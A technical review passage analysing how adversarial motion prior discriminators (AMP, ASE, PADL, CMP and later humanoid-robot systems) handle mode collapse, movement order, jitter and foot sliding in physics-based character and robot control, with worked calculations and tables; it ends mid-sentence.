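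In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this repetition to noisy policy updates combined with a discriminator that emphasises a few high-reward behaviours. Their explanation requires a discriminator that is far from ideal, because an ideal one gives the highest rewards to the motions the policy performs too rarely. They make this argument in their introduction to motivate a different method.

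A task reward can make collapse worthwhile even with an ideal discriminator. When task and style have equal weight, the collapsed policy gets no more total reward from B than from A if A's task reward is at least 0.444 higher, which is the difference between the two style rewards. For example, if A is a walk at exactly the commanded speed in the speed task and B is a run, B earns less total reward when it is more than about 1.5 m/s too fast.

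A character that is always commanded to walk should never run. But AMP's discriminator doesn't receive the command, so it compares the character's motion with the whole collection. Because walking makes up only half of the data, the walk gets a style reward of 0.556 instead of 0.75.

### What a two-state window leaves unchecked

AMP's discriminator scores each transition separately, so the style reward depends on how often transitions occur but not on their order. For example, a dance might consist of two steps to the left followed by two steps to the right, with the dancer returning to the same still stance after every step. A character that alternates between left and right produces the same transitions in the same proportions. The ideal discriminator therefore returns 0 throughout, and the character earns a style reward of 0.75, as a perfect imitator would. A discriminator could detect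 the error only if its input were long enough to include parts of two successive steps.

An unfinished movement is easier to detect. If the character repeats the first half of a clip and never does the second, it produces the first half's transitions twice as often as the clip does, and the ideal reward falls to about 0.556, as it did for A. Returning to the start lowers the reward a little further because the clip doesn't show that movement, but a return that takes 2 transitions in a cycle of 30 affects only 7% of the steps. The discriminator can detect that the second half is missing from the policy's motion overall, but not whether any particular attempt reached its end.

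Ideal and real discriminators differ most on movements that are too small. Suppose the performer's arm swings like a pendulum. On a suitably scaled graph of the arm's angle against its angular velocity, the swing traces a circle. A character whose arm swings 5% less far at the same tempo traces a smaller circle inside the first without touching it, so the ideal discriminator never rewards the smaller swing.

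A real discriminator's output would have to rise from −1 to +1 within 5% of the circle's radius while staying nearly flat on the performer's circle, where the gradient penalty applies. The discriminator may instead return a value close to 0 for both swings, which gives the undersized one a reward of about 0.75. Real recordings also contain swings of different sizes, so the performer's circle becomes a band, and a character can stay at the band's inner edge. Undersized movement is therefore a plausible form of discriminator exploitation, but this is a deduction from the formulas, not an observed case.

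### A skill variable that has to affect the motion

In AMP's single-clip experiments, the policy's only input was the state of the body. With several clips and no task, such a policy has no input that specifies which behaviour to perform. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ASE*, added one, a skill variable. ASE stands for adversarial skill embeddings, and it divides control between two policies:

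- The low-level policy takes the body's state and a skill variable, and outputs joint targets 30 times per second.
- The high-level policy takes the body's state and a goal, and chooses a skill variable 6 times per second.

The low-level policy trains first, without a task. The training code draws a random skill variable (a point on a high-dimensional sphere), keeps it for a number of steps and then draws another. The policy has to turn these points into motion that resembles 187 clips, about half an hour of everyday locomotion and sword-and-shield fighting. This stage took 10 billion time steps, or roughly ten years of simulated time. The high-level policy then learns each task by choosing among the skills.

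The discriminator's reward doesn't stop the low-level policy from ignoring the skill variable and doing the same thing every time. ASE therefore adds a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much the motion reveals about the skill variable behind it. The exact quantity is too hard to compute, so a second network, the encoder, looks at a transition and estimates the skill variable. The reward becomes

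r = −log(1 − D) + β log q(z | s, s′)

where D is the discriminator's probability that the transition is real, z is the skill variable, s and s′ are the two states, q is the probability density that the encoder assigns to the true skill variable, and β is a weight. In ASE's version, the last term rises with the cosine of the angle between the encoder's estimate and the true value. If the motion doesn't depend on the skill variable, this cosine averages 0. If every skill produces a recognisably different motion, it can approach 1.

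Training also includes a diversity term, which compares the policy's outputs for two random skill variables in the same state and adds a penalty of (K/d − 1)². K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of joint targets, a measure of how much they differ. The distance d between the skill variables ranges from 0 for identical ones to 1 for opposite ones. A policy that ignores the skill variable has K = 0 and incurs a penalty of 1 for every pair.

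Both terms encourage differences between skills, but neither depends on the reference motion. A policy could satisfy both with a hundred slightly different ways of standing still, if the encoder could tell them apart. The incentive to cover the data must therefore still come from the discriminator.

To measure coverage, Peng and colleagues ran the low-level policy 1,000 times with random skill variables. They matched each transition in a run to the clip containing the most similar transition, then assigned the run to the clip with the most matches. Without the two extra terms, a large share of the runs matched a single clip of a person standing idle. With both terms, the runs spread much more evenly over the clips. This test measures coverage directly but doesn't measure quality, because every run is assigned to some clip, however poor the match, and a short fragment counts as much as a complete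 performance.

They also changed the skill variable partway through about 1,000 runs and recorded the matching clip before and after. The full method produced about 10% of all possible pairs of clips, and removing the terms reduced this substantially. The 10% must refer to a subset of the clips, because 1,000 runs can show at most 3% of the 34,969 ordered pairs that the 187 clips form. The plot covers the 50 clips with the most matches, which have 2,500 pairs.

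The table gives the average task returns, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a high-level policy used each version of the low-level policy.

| Task | Neither term | Diversity only | Mutual information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with the sword tip | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Move at a target speed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Move one way while facing another | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
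| Go to a location | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Knock over a target | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Most of the benefit comes from the mutual-information term. Adding the diversity term makes almost no difference to these returns, although it produces more connections between skills. Coverage matters most when the task needs varied movements. For moving at a target speed, even the version with neither term reaches a return of 0.87.

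Task return is a poor measure of motion quality, however. Policies trained from scratch, with no motion data, earned higher returns than the full method on every task except reaching, often with frantic, unnatural movements. The evidence on how the motions look consists of images and video, with no numerical measure.

ASE reduces mode collapse, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its policy still can't reproduce the full variety of a large dataset. Tan and colleagues compared random skills from ASE with their own method, which they trained on two hours of combat motion. They describe the ASE character as upright but repetitive. The comparison is based on images and video, so it doesn't show how many behaviours were missing.

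### A discriminator that receives the intended motion

The skill variable changes the policy's input. *PADL* (Juravsky, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a system for directing a character with written commands such as "shield charge forward", also changes the discriminator's input. Its data is 131 clips totaling about nine minutes, with 265 captions. A separate network first converts each clip and its captions into similar lists of 128 numbers. During training, the policy and the discriminator both receive the list for a randomly chosen clip.

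The discriminator learns to accept only transitions from the commanded clip. Its negative examples include the policy's transitions and real transitions from the other clips. In the example of A and B, a policy that does A when the command is B earns nothing from an ideal discriminator, even though A is real recorded motion. Under AMP it would have earned 0.556. Training repeatedly commands every clip, so the policy can no longer get a moderate reward by staying with one.

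This protection doesn't cover the order of movements within a single clip, because the discriminator still scores one transition at a time. It can also fail when the task reward's weight is too high. Juravsky and colleagues report that the policy may then ignore the requested skill and complete the task with unnatural movements. They therefore adjusted the weight automatically during training for two of their three tasks.

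Juravsky and colleagues measure coverage as the share of a clip's states that come within a chosen distance of some state in a 10-second run. Repeating a fragment or making movements too small to reach the clip's extremes would lower this share. A change of order would not be detected, because each state may match any moment of the run. By this measure, the 128-number lists worked better than two other ways of representing the captions, but all three systems used the same kind of discriminator. Juravsky and colleagues also write that their system reduces mode collapse compared with AMP and ASE, but they give no coverage figures for either. Their more specific evidence is an early experiment in which they added language control to an ASE policy and found that the more complicated skills were often missing.

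The style reward can also depend on the robot's situation. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* uses three clips to train one policy for a Unitree G1, with separate discriminators for getting up and for locomotion. The recovery discriminator supplies the style reward when the robot tilts past a threshold. Otherwise, the locomotion discriminator supplies it, and this discriminator also receives the commanded speed. The paper gives the threshold as about 37°, but its formula switches at about 66°. The sine of 37° is about 0.6, whereas the formula requires 1 minus the cosine of the tilt to exceed 0.6.

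This arrangement prevents a robot on the ground from earning style reward by resembling some part of a walk. It also separates walking from running at zero and full speed, because all the reference transitions come from the walking clip at zero speed and from the running clip at full speed. At half speed, each clip supplies half of the transitions, which recreates the example of A and B. The ideal discriminator would then favour a policy that walks half of the time and runs the other half over one that jogs steadily, since jogging may not appear in either clip.

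In the hardware demonstration, the robot got up from its front and from its back, then walked and ran. Only the policy runs on the robot, so the rule for switching discriminators is no longer needed, but an operator must still enable the higher speeds. The demonstration shows that one policy can learn all three behaviours with this method. It does not show that separate discriminators were necessary, because the authors did not train a comparison policy with a single discriminator. They also report no coverage or task returns.

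### When one motion dominates the data

Reference motion rarely contains behaviours in the proportions that a task requires. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, propose adjusting these proportions for each goal. Their method, CMP, trains a network to score each reference motion's relevance to the character's current situation, such as the direction and distance of a target. The network learns from the policy's own experience which motions led to better results than expected in each situation. A second training term keeps the network close to the reference data.

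CMP turns these scores into weights that average 1 before clipping. A motion clip with a weight of 2 counts as if it occurred twice as often. A small additional network uses the weighted clips to learn a correction to the ordinary discriminator's score. By the end of training, long walking clips had high weights when the target was just ahead, and fast running had high weights when the target was far ahead.

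To test the effect of unbalanced data, Mo and colleagues repeated every walking clip up to 100 times and left the other clips unchanged. The character's task was to reach a target location.

| Copies of each walking clip | Task return, AMP | Task return, AMP with CMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 467 |
| 2 | 395 | 461 |
| 5 | 382 | 462 |
| 20 | 361 | 458 |
| 100 | 361 | 454 |

AMP loses 11.5% of its return and CMP at most 2.8%. AMP could lose return even if its discriminator measured resemblance to the data correctly, because repeating some clips can make the data unsuitable for the task. Suppose the data was originally half walking and half running, and the policy did both equally. With 100 copies of the walking clips, running makes up only 1% of the data. Under the logarithmic reward in these experiments, an ideal discriminator would then cut the reward for running from 0.69 to 0.02 per step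 and raise the reward for walking from 0.69 to 1.09.

CMP also reached a higher final return than AMP on all five tasks in the study, for instance 480 compared with 299 when the character had to move in one direction while facing another. Matching motions to situations may not explain all of the gain. When Mo and colleagues shuffled the relevance weights among the motions, the policy for dribbling a ball learned more slowly but still reached a competitive return.

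Mo and colleagues measured task return and learning speed but not how many clips the policy used, and they left direct evaluation of motion quality to future work. The relevance network also depends on what the policy has already tried. If the policy has never tried running, its experience provides no evidence that running would help. They list insufficient exploration among the method's limitations.

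## Jitter that a discriminator fails to penalise

Jitter is rapid, small, back-and-forth movement that the reference motion lacks, such as a knee that trembles while the character stands. A discriminator that receives only two states at a time cannot check the order of movements in a dance, but it should be well suited to detecting jitter, which lasts only a fraction of a second. Published accounts of AMP-style systems mention jitter, but the best-documented case arose where the policy received no style reward.

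### Measuring jitter

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a common physical measure of jitter. The table compares an ordinary arm swing with a tremor that has a fiftieth of its amplitude and ten times its frequency. Both are sine waves with invented values.

| Peak value | Swing, once per second | Tremor, 10 times per second |
|---|---|---|
| Angle (rad) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Velocity (rad/s) | 3.1 | 0.63 |
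| Acceleration (rad/s²) | 20 | 39 |
| Jerk (rad/s³) | 124 | 2,480 |

The tremor is barely visible in the angle, but its jerk is 20 times that of the swing. A punch that lands or a foot that hits the ground also produces high jerk, so a fair test compares the character's jerk with that of the reference motion.

Robotics papers more often measure the policy's commands. If a_t is the list of joint targets at step t, two common penalties are

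‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² and ‖a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}‖²

*Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two penalties. The first measures how much the targets change between steps, and the second measures how much that change varies from one step to the next. Only the second distinguishes shaking from steady movement. If one target advances steadily by 0.1 per step, the first penalty is 0.01 and the second is 0. If the target alternates between +0.05 and −0.05, the first is still 0.01, but the second is 0.04.

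Neither penalty measures the movement itself. A limb's inertia can smooth out abrupt commands, and a hard landing can shake a leg even when its targets are constant. The original AMP and ASE papers don't report jerk or changes in action, so their only evidence on jitter is video and written descriptions.

### The ASE character that kept changing skills

ASE's low-level policy has learned to produce natural motion for any skill the high-level policy chooses, but a sequence of these skills can still look unnatural. Peng and colleagues report that if the high-level policy's choice changes drastically from one decision to the next, the character constantly switches between skills and its movements become jittery.

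The high-level policy can change the skill every five steps, but the low-level policy was rarely trained on changes that fast. During low-level training, each skill lasted between 1 and 150 steps. If the training code drew these lengths uniformly, the average was about 2.5 seconds, and only 0.13% of steps belonged to skills that lasted five steps or fewer. Peng and colleagues chose the five-step interval partly to limit jitter, since a high-level policy that acted at every step, 30 times per second, could switch skills even more often.

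The AMP paper had already described a similar weakness in two-level controllers that learn their skills by motion tracking. The high-level controller may choose inputs unlike those the low-level one received in training, and the resulting motion can be unnatural even if the low-level controller imitated its clips well.

The ASE jitter appeared when the high-level policy learned from the task reward alone. Peng and colleagues then added a style reward from the frozen discriminator they had used to train the low-level policy. They weighted the task reward at 0.9 and the style reward at 0.1. They report much smoother motion and more natural transitions between skills, and show the comparison in a video.

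In this case the discriminator did penalise jitter, or at least enough of what came with it to make a visible difference. One likely reason is that an abrupt switch affects the whole body. For a moment the character has the pose of one skill and the velocities of another, a combination that may not appear in any of the clips.

A small weight on the style reward can be enough to discourage jitter, because switching skills rapidly may bring little task reward. If a jittery transition lowers the discriminator's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, ASE's logarithmic reward falls from 0.69 to 0.11, which lowers the high-level policy's reward by 0.059 per step after weighting. Jitter would have to raise the unweighted task reward by about 0.065 per step to offset this loss.

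The low-level policy is more likely to have exploited the discriminator, because it did learn from the style reward. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it still occasionally jitters and jerks suddenly. They don't report the style reward for these movements, so it is unclear whether the discriminator scored them highly.

Two other parts of the training could have contributed to the jitter. ASE rewards the low-level policy when the encoder can identify the current skill from a transition, and a tremor unique to one skill would make that skill easier to identify. The policy also adds random noise to its joint targets during training. The noise has a fixed standard deviation of 0.05, so the policy can't learn to reduce it, and its motion during training shakes a little whatever the discriminator rewards.

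### What two states reveal about a tremor

Suppose an elbow turns at +0.5 rad/s in the first state of a transition and −0.5 rad/s in the second. This is ordinary, since a similar reversal happens whenever a swinging limb changes direction. Fifteen reversals in half a second would be very strange, but each transition contains at most one.

An ideal discriminator would still penalise a constant tremor, because it compares how often each transition occurs in the reference data and in the policy's motion. If such reversals make up 5% of the reference transitions and all of the policy's, the ideal style reward for them is 1 − (1/1.05)², or about 0.09. To escape the penalty, the policy would have to match the 5% proportion overall. It could do this by making the character tremble for one second in every 20, with no reversals the rest of the time. Reversals would then be as common as in the reference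 data but concentrated in short bursts.

Even that would require unusual reference motion, because the discriminator also receives the joint angles. An arm swing reverses direction once at the front and once at the back, whereas a tremor makes both reversals at almost the same angle, with the rest of the body in almost the same position. The clips would have to contain both reversals in that pose, as they might if the performer stood and swayed slightly.

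A real discriminator is easier to fool because the gradient penalty favours scores that change little around the reference motion. A tremor of 0.01 rad changes the joint angles only slightly, so the discriminator may give the jittering and reference poses almost the same score. Velocity features help because the tremor in the table reaches 0.63 rad/s. But the velocity is zero at both ends of each swing, so a state recorded there shows little sign of movement.

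### The 40 simulation steps between states

AMP simulates 1,200 physics steps per second but records only 30 states, so the simulation advances 40 steps from one state to the next, and the discriminator receives no information about what happens in between.

Recording states 30 times per second can hide fast vibration. A joint that vibrates exactly 30 times per second completes one cycle between recorded states and returns to the same angle and velocity. If the states always fall at the end of a swing, where the velocity is zero, the joint appears still. If they fall mid-swing, the angle stays constant while the velocity feature shows movement, and a discriminator could learn to recognise this contradiction. A vibration of 29 cycles per second produces the same sequence of angles as a slow sway of one cycle per second.

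The policy cannot command such a vibration directly because it keeps each joint target for all 40 simulation steps. The fastest pattern it can command alternates at 15 cycles per second, which changes the recorded states. Faster vibration would have to come from the physics, for example from a stiff joint controller that repeatedly overshoots its target or a foot that bounces against the ground.

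Peng and colleagues do not report measurements between the policy's steps, so it is unknown whether this happened in AMP. The vibration might not matter for animation, since a video at 30 frames per second would also miss it, but a robot's motors and gears would still have to produce it.

### Steep scores and overshooting

When Peng and colleagues removed AMP's gradient penalty, performance on the single-clip tasks tended to fluctuate widely during training, and the final policies had noticeable visual artefacts. With the penalty, training was more stable and many skills took much less time to learn. The experiment mainly concerns this instability over training, which is slower than jitter. It may also be relevant to jitter, but Peng and colleagues refer readers to a video for the artefacts and do not say in the text whether the artefacts included jitter.

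They attribute the instability to overshooting, which the penalty is meant to prevent. Suppose the discriminator's output D is 0.2 when the character raises its arm exactly as high as the performer did, and D rises by 3 for every extra radian. The policy can then increase its style reward from 0.84 to the maximum of 1 by raising the arm another 0.27 rad. With a slope of 0.3, the same overshoot would increase the reward by only 0.03. The penalty discourages the steep slope by adding 45 to the discriminator's loss in this one-feature example, compared with 0.45 for the gentle slope.

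The discriminator then learns that the raised arm comes from the policy and lowers its score, which can send the policy too far the other way. A minimal model shows how this can continue indefinitely. Let x be the policy's error in arm height, with x = 0 for the real motion, and let the discriminator be D = s·x, where s is its slope. Near a perfect match, AMP's reward and loss push the two quantities in these directions:

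- x changes in proportion to 0.5s;
- s changes in proportion to −2x − 10s.

The term −10s comes from the gradient penalty. Without it, a positive slope pushes the arm too high, the error makes the slope negative, and the negative slope pushes the arm below the correct height. The cycle then repeats. With the penalty, the slope shrinks towards zero and the arm settles at the correct height.

In this model, the arm's height rises and falls from one training round to the next, not within a single movement. A policy saved at the wrong moment would hold its arm too high or too low but wouldn't necessarily shake, so large fluctuations during training are not evidence of jitter in the finished policy.

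A gradient penalty on the discriminator does not guarantee smooth motion. ASE's low-level policy occasionally jittered even though its discriminator was trained with one. The penalty's coefficient was 5, the same as AMP's effective coefficient (10, which AMP then halves), but the two are not strictly comparable because ASE's discriminator, unlike AMP's, outputs a probability.

### Longer windows and smoothness penalties on humanoid robots

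Two recent systems for the Unitree G1 humanoid give the discriminator a longer input and penalise abrupt movement directly. Zhao and colleagues trained a single policy to walk and to get up after a fall. The other system, *Hiking in the Wild*, handles stairs, gaps and platforms. The original AMP and ASE are included for comparison.

| System | Policy steps per second | Discriminator input | Separate penalties for abruptness |
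|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 30 | Two states, including velocities | None |
| ASE | 30 | Two states, including velocities | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | 50 | Five states, joint angles only | Both action penalties above, joint acceleration |
| Zhu and colleagues | 50 | Short sequences of states | Change of action, joint acceleration |

Zhu and colleagues say they use sequences to capture the dynamics of motion better, and Zhao and colleagues describe their window as a way to give the discriminator temporal context. But five states at 50 per second span only 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.033 seconds for an AMP transition. One cycle of a 10 Hz tremor takes 0.1 seconds, so a five-state window is far too short to show a long series of reversals.

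The five-state window also makes up for some of the missing velocity features, without which the AMP character held a pose instead of rolling.

Giving the discriminator more states helps it detect a held pose more than it helps it detect a tremor. The next table illustrates this with two invented movements of a single joint. For each movement, it gives the distance in radians between the series of joint angles and the nearest series in which the joint doesn't move. The greater this distance, the more gradually the discriminator's score can change between the two series.

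| Movement | Two angles | Five angles |
|---|---|---|
| Steady turn of 0.1 rad per step | 0.071 | 0.316 |
| Tremor between +0.01 and −0.01 rad, reversing at every step | 0.014 | 0.022 |

Increasing the number of angles from two to five makes the steady turn about 4.5 times as distinct from stillness, but the tremor only about 1.5 times as distinct, because the turning joint moves further from its starting point at every step while the trembling joint keeps returning to it.

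Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that their character moves smoothly. They compared it with HoST, which teaches humanoids to stand up without using reference motion. HoST's robot got up with abrupt, uncoordinated limb movements. In plots of the left hip and knee, joint acceleration had noticeably fewer sudden fluctuations under Zhao and colleagues' policy than under HoST.

They credit AMP for the difference, but their policy also went through training stages that HoST did not. It first learned to copy two specialised policies, one for walking and one for getting up, and then trained further on uneven ground. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the five-state window from that of the smoothness penalties, because their policy had both.

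Zhu and colleagues removed the style reward in one experiment, but they measured how often and how quickly the robot reached its goal, not how smoothly it moved. Neither paper tests a shorter window or removes the smoothness penalties, so neither shows how window length or those penalties affect jitter.

### Why designers add smoothness penalties

One explanation for the extra penalties, such as the one on joint acceleration, is that the discriminator doesn't reliably give low scores to unnatural accelerations, so the style reward alone doesn't produce smooth enough motion. ASE offers some support for this view. It suggests adding an energy-efficiency objective to reduce artefacts such as jitter and overly energetic recoveries from falls, but doesn't test it. The character is simulated and has no motors to protect, so the purpose would be to make the motion look better.

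The other explanation is that the penalties protect the robot. Zhao and colleagues also penalise large torques, mechanical power, and joints that approach their limits, while Zhu and colleagues penalise torque and energy use. These terms concern what the hardware can tolerate, regardless of how the motion looks. A real robot also responds less predictably than a simulated one, so Zhao and colleagues varied motor strength and delayed actions by up to 100 milliseconds during training. A policy that depends on rapid, exactly timed corrections is likely to cope badly with such delays.

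This explanation fits the action penalties particularly well, because the discriminator in AMP never receives the policy's actions. Two series of commands can produce almost the same movement in simulation while one makes the motors work much harder. Even an ideal discriminator would score the two movements almost equally, so a designer who cares about the difference has to add another reward. Action penalties also predate the use of style rewards on these robots. The hand-written reward that Escontrela, Peng and colleagues compared with AMP in 2022 already penalised abrupt changes in action.

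In Zhao and colleagues' reward for walking, the change of action has a weight of 0.03, the second action penalty has a weight of 0.05, and the style reward has a weight of 5. If all 20 joint targets alternated between +0.05 and −0.05, the two action penalties would reduce the total reward by 0.046 per step. A drop of 0.009 in the style reward, before weighting, would reduce it by about the same amount. The action penalties therefore matter most when the discriminator barely responds to the shaking. This could happen because it fails to detect a visible tremor or because the shaking exists mainly in the commands.

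Hardware protection is enough to explain the penalties in the two G1 systems, so their presence is weak evidence about the quality of the style reward. Removing the penalties in simulation and comparing the robot's jerk with that of the reference motion would show whether the style reward can produce natural movement without them.

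## Foot sliding and contact errors outside the discriminator's features

AMP's discriminator receives no contact forces, so it has no direct measurement of foot sliding, in which a foot that should be planted drifts across the floor.

Foot sliding is an old problem in animation without physics simulation, where nothing ties the feet to the ground. The software moves the body along a path and sets the joint angles separately, so the feet drift when the two don't match. *UniMate* (2026), which describes a model that animates skeletons of many shapes, reports sliding in 10.7% of the frames in which a foot was near the ground. Foot locking, which pins the foot in place afterwards, reduced this to 2.3%.

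Physics simulations usually let a foot slide only when the horizontal force on it would exceed the vertical force multiplied by a friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.8, a foot that carries the whole body can resist a horizontal force of up to 80% of body weight. If it slides forwards anyway, friction slows the body by about 0.26 m/s in a thirtieth of a second, so the character can't glide for long on its supporting foot. A foot that carries a tenth of the weight starts to slide at a tenth of the horizontal force, and friction then slows the body a tenth as much. Sliding is therefore most likely just after a foot lands, just before it lifts off, or when it drags along the floor between steps.

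Friction can even correct foot sliding in a recording. *ADAPT* (Schreiner, Netterstrøm et al., 2024) trained a simulated character to copy recordings from motion-capture suits, which measure the orientation of the limbs but not their position in the room. When the character copied one recording with heavy sliding, its feet stayed planted. The paper shows this only in a figure, since none of its four performance measures covers sliding.

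A policy can also exploit errors in simulated contact. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026), which does not use AMP, the physics engine produced false impulses when the edge of a tilted wheel cut into the ground. The policy quickly learned to use them as free propulsion. A discriminator with AMP's features would have received the resulting movement but not the impulses that caused it.

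### How small a slide people notice

*Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup* (Pražák, Hoyet and O'Sullivan, 2011) found that participants could perceive foot slides of less than 21 mm in most conditions. They always preferred corrected animations to sliding ones, however large the correction. They even preferred a simple method that lengthens the character's limbs to a more complex one that adjusts the joints and smooths the path. *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* suggests that a moving camera may hide somewhat larger slides.

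Some robotics measures are much coarser. *Motion Retargeting with Spatiotemporal Preferences for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) counts a planted foot as sliding only if it moves more than 1 cm between frames, which is 30 cm/s at 30 frames per second. This misses a foot that slides at 10 cm/s, even though it travels 5 cm in half a second. *PhysDiff* (2022) avoids the problem by averaging the horizontal movement of every foot that touches the ground in two consecutive frames.

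### How a slide appears in AMP's features

The discriminator can infer a foot's speed over the ground only by combining the foot's position relative to the pelvis with the pelvis's velocity.

If the body moves forwards at 1.5 m/s, a planted foot moves backwards at 1.5 m/s relative to the pelvis, or 50 mm per frame at 30 frames per second. If the foot slides forwards at 0.1 m/s, it moves backwards at only 1.4 m/s, or 46.7 mm per frame, a difference of about 3 mm per frame.

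A planted foot moves backwards relative to the pelvis at 1.4 m/s in any normal walk at that speed, and the pelvis moves forwards at 1.5 m/s in a slightly faster one. Each speed is normal by itself, but if they occur together, the foot slides forwards at 0.1 m/s. If the reference motion covers many speeds, then to detect this error the discriminator has to learn exactly how the movement of the pelvis relates to that of the legs.

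Joint velocities make the slide a little easier to detect. If the leg swings from the hip like a rigid stick 0.9 m long, the slide lowers the hip's angular speed from 1.67 to 1.56 rad/s. However, the gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from using such a small difference, as it probably did in the roll without velocity features. By the same weighted-sum calculation, the penalty would be about 200 if the discriminator scored the slide 1 point lower based on hip speed alone.

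The discriminator must also infer whether the foot is on the ground. Peng and colleagues' feature list omits pelvis height, so raising the whole body by a centimetre leaves every feature unchanged. The list in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* includes pelvis height but omits contact forces and contact states, which would show whether a foot at floor level is carrying the whole body or only brushing the ground.

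In the G1 system of Zhao and colleagues, the discriminator receives only joint angles, so it has no information about sliding. A robot that makes perfect walking movements on ice but barely advances would produce the same input as one that walks normally. Even an ideal discriminator would return 0 for both, which gives a style reward of 0.75. Only another part of the reward, such as the term for matching a commanded speed, could differ between the two.

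### Whether a policy gains anything by sliding

When the discriminator barely responds to foot sliding, the policy loses little style reward by sliding, but this doesn't explain why sliding would be favored. It may help with balance, because a character that drags a foot along the floor instead of lifting it always has a second point of support nearby.

Some designers penalise sliding directly. *TTT-Parkour* (2026), which uses AMP's style reward formula with a weight of 0.25, also subtracts 0.4 times the horizontal speed of each foot in contact with the ground. A foot sliding at 0.1 m/s lowers the total reward by 0.04 per step, the same as a drop of 0.16 in the unweighted style reward. The penalty uses foot contact and speed over the ground, which AMP's features leave implicit.

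Adding terms like this can cause other problems. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), an AMP policy trained with hand-written rewards for foot contact, leg swing and foot clearance did not learn to walk reliably. Its reference motion was trotting on flat ground, and it almost never got over hurdles. According to the paper, this happened because the discriminator favoured flat-ground motion while the extra terms restricted the legs further. The experiment added many terms at once, so it doesn't show what a sliding penalty would do by itself.

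No published experiment appears to show a policy gaining style reward by sliding its feet. This is plausible, but direct evidence would require measuring the style reward together with the speed of the foot bearing weight. Training a second discriminator that also receives each foot's velocity over the ground would then show whether the policy slid because the first discriminator lacked that feature.

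### Reference motion that already slides

A policy might also slide because its reference motion does. *The Last Mile to Production Readiness* (2026) traces sliding in motion captured from video to errors in the estimated body path and joint positions. Retargeting, which fits a recorded motion to a body with different proportions, can add more sliding.

Suppose a performer with legs 0.9 m long walks at 1.5 m/s, and a robot with legs 0.6 m long copies the joint angles. The robot's planted foot moves backwards at only 1.0 m/s relative to its pelvis. If the pelvis also copies the performer's speed of 1.5 m/s, the foot slides forwards at 0.5 m/s. Reducing the pelvis speed by a third removes the slide in this simple case. Real bodies also differ in the proportions of thigh, shin and foot, so some sliding usually remains unless the retargeting method prevents it.

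*OmniRetarget* (2025) measured the foot sliding that remains in robot maker Unitree's version of LAFAN1, a widely used motion-capture collection, and found that the feet slid during 6% of the time they should have been planted. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* takes its three clips from LAFAN1 and fits them to Unitree's G1 robot by inverse kinematics (calculating joint angles from desired body positions), so AMP policies do learn from this kind of data.

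The typical slide may be too slow to matter. *ReActor* (2026) measured the average speed of the G1's feet while the performer's feet were on the ground. The average was 1.25 cm/s for GMR, a common retargeting method, and 2.00 cm/s for *OmniRetarget*. *OmniRetarget*'s own tests, which used different clips and a different measure, had found no sliding. At 2 cm/s, a foot moves 1 cm in half a second. But the standard deviation for GMR was 3.86 cm/s, about three times the average, so the feet probably slide much more in a few clips. *ReActor*'s method, which retargets motion by having a simulated robot follow it, reduced the average to 0.17 cm/s.

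An ideal discriminator would reward a policy for reproducing any error in the reference recordings, including a slow foot slide. But if a real discriminator is too insensitive to penalise a slide of 2 cm/s, it is also too insensitive to reward the policy for copying one. Sliding in the recordings is therefore most likely to affect the policy when the slide is large, but friction makes large slides harder to copy.

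Reference motion can teach a character to glide when its body allows it. *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors* (Cheng et al., 2026) used an AMP style reward to teach a humanoid on roller skates two gliding techniques from human demonstrations. A robot on wheels doesn't have to overcome the friction that holds an ordinary sole in place, so we can infer little about walking from this result.

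Motion-tracking experiments have tested how retargeting errors affect policies trained on the retargeted motions. *OmniRetarget* compares its method with three earlier ones, and the table shows part of that comparison. "Sliding" is the share of planned contact time during which a foot slid, and "success" is the share of attempts that the trained policies completed.

| Retargeting method | Sliding, terrain | Success, terrain | Sliding, objects | Success, objects |
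|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHC | 15% | 53% | 5% | 71% |
| GMR | 4% | 79% | 2% | 51% |
| VideoMimic | 14% | 52% | 12% | 4% |
| *OmniRetarget* | 0% | 95% | 0% | 82% |

On terrain, policies trained on data with less foot sliding succeeded more often. With objects, GMR's data had less sliding than PHC's but produced a worse policy, probably because it often placed the robot's hands inside the object. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) lists feet sunk into the ground, intersecting body parts and sudden jumps in velocity as the critical errors, but not sliding. On LAFAN1 itself, policies trained on Unitree's version and on the version without sliding succeeded every time. None of these policies learned from a discriminator, and a policy can complete a motion even if its feet slide.

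### Replacing body movement with forces and contact

*Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) argues that AMP policies copy the visible pattern of a motion more than its underlying dynamics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, whose title stands for Adversarial Dynamics Priors, replaced AMP's features altogether. Their aim was to help a humanoid recover from pushes, and their discriminator receives:

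- the velocity of the centre of mass;
- the body's angular momentum, and the rate at which its horizontal components change;
- the force on each foot, divided by the robot's weight;
- an indicator for each foot that is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise.

The discriminator also receives the commanded velocity and the robot's deviation from it. Each input covers eight time steps and contains no joint angles or foot positions.

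Motion clips don't contain contact forces, so Lee and colleagues calculated reference data by trajectory optimisation, which searches for the movement with the lowest cost that obeys given constraints. Their model treats the robot as a single rigid body with two points of contact:

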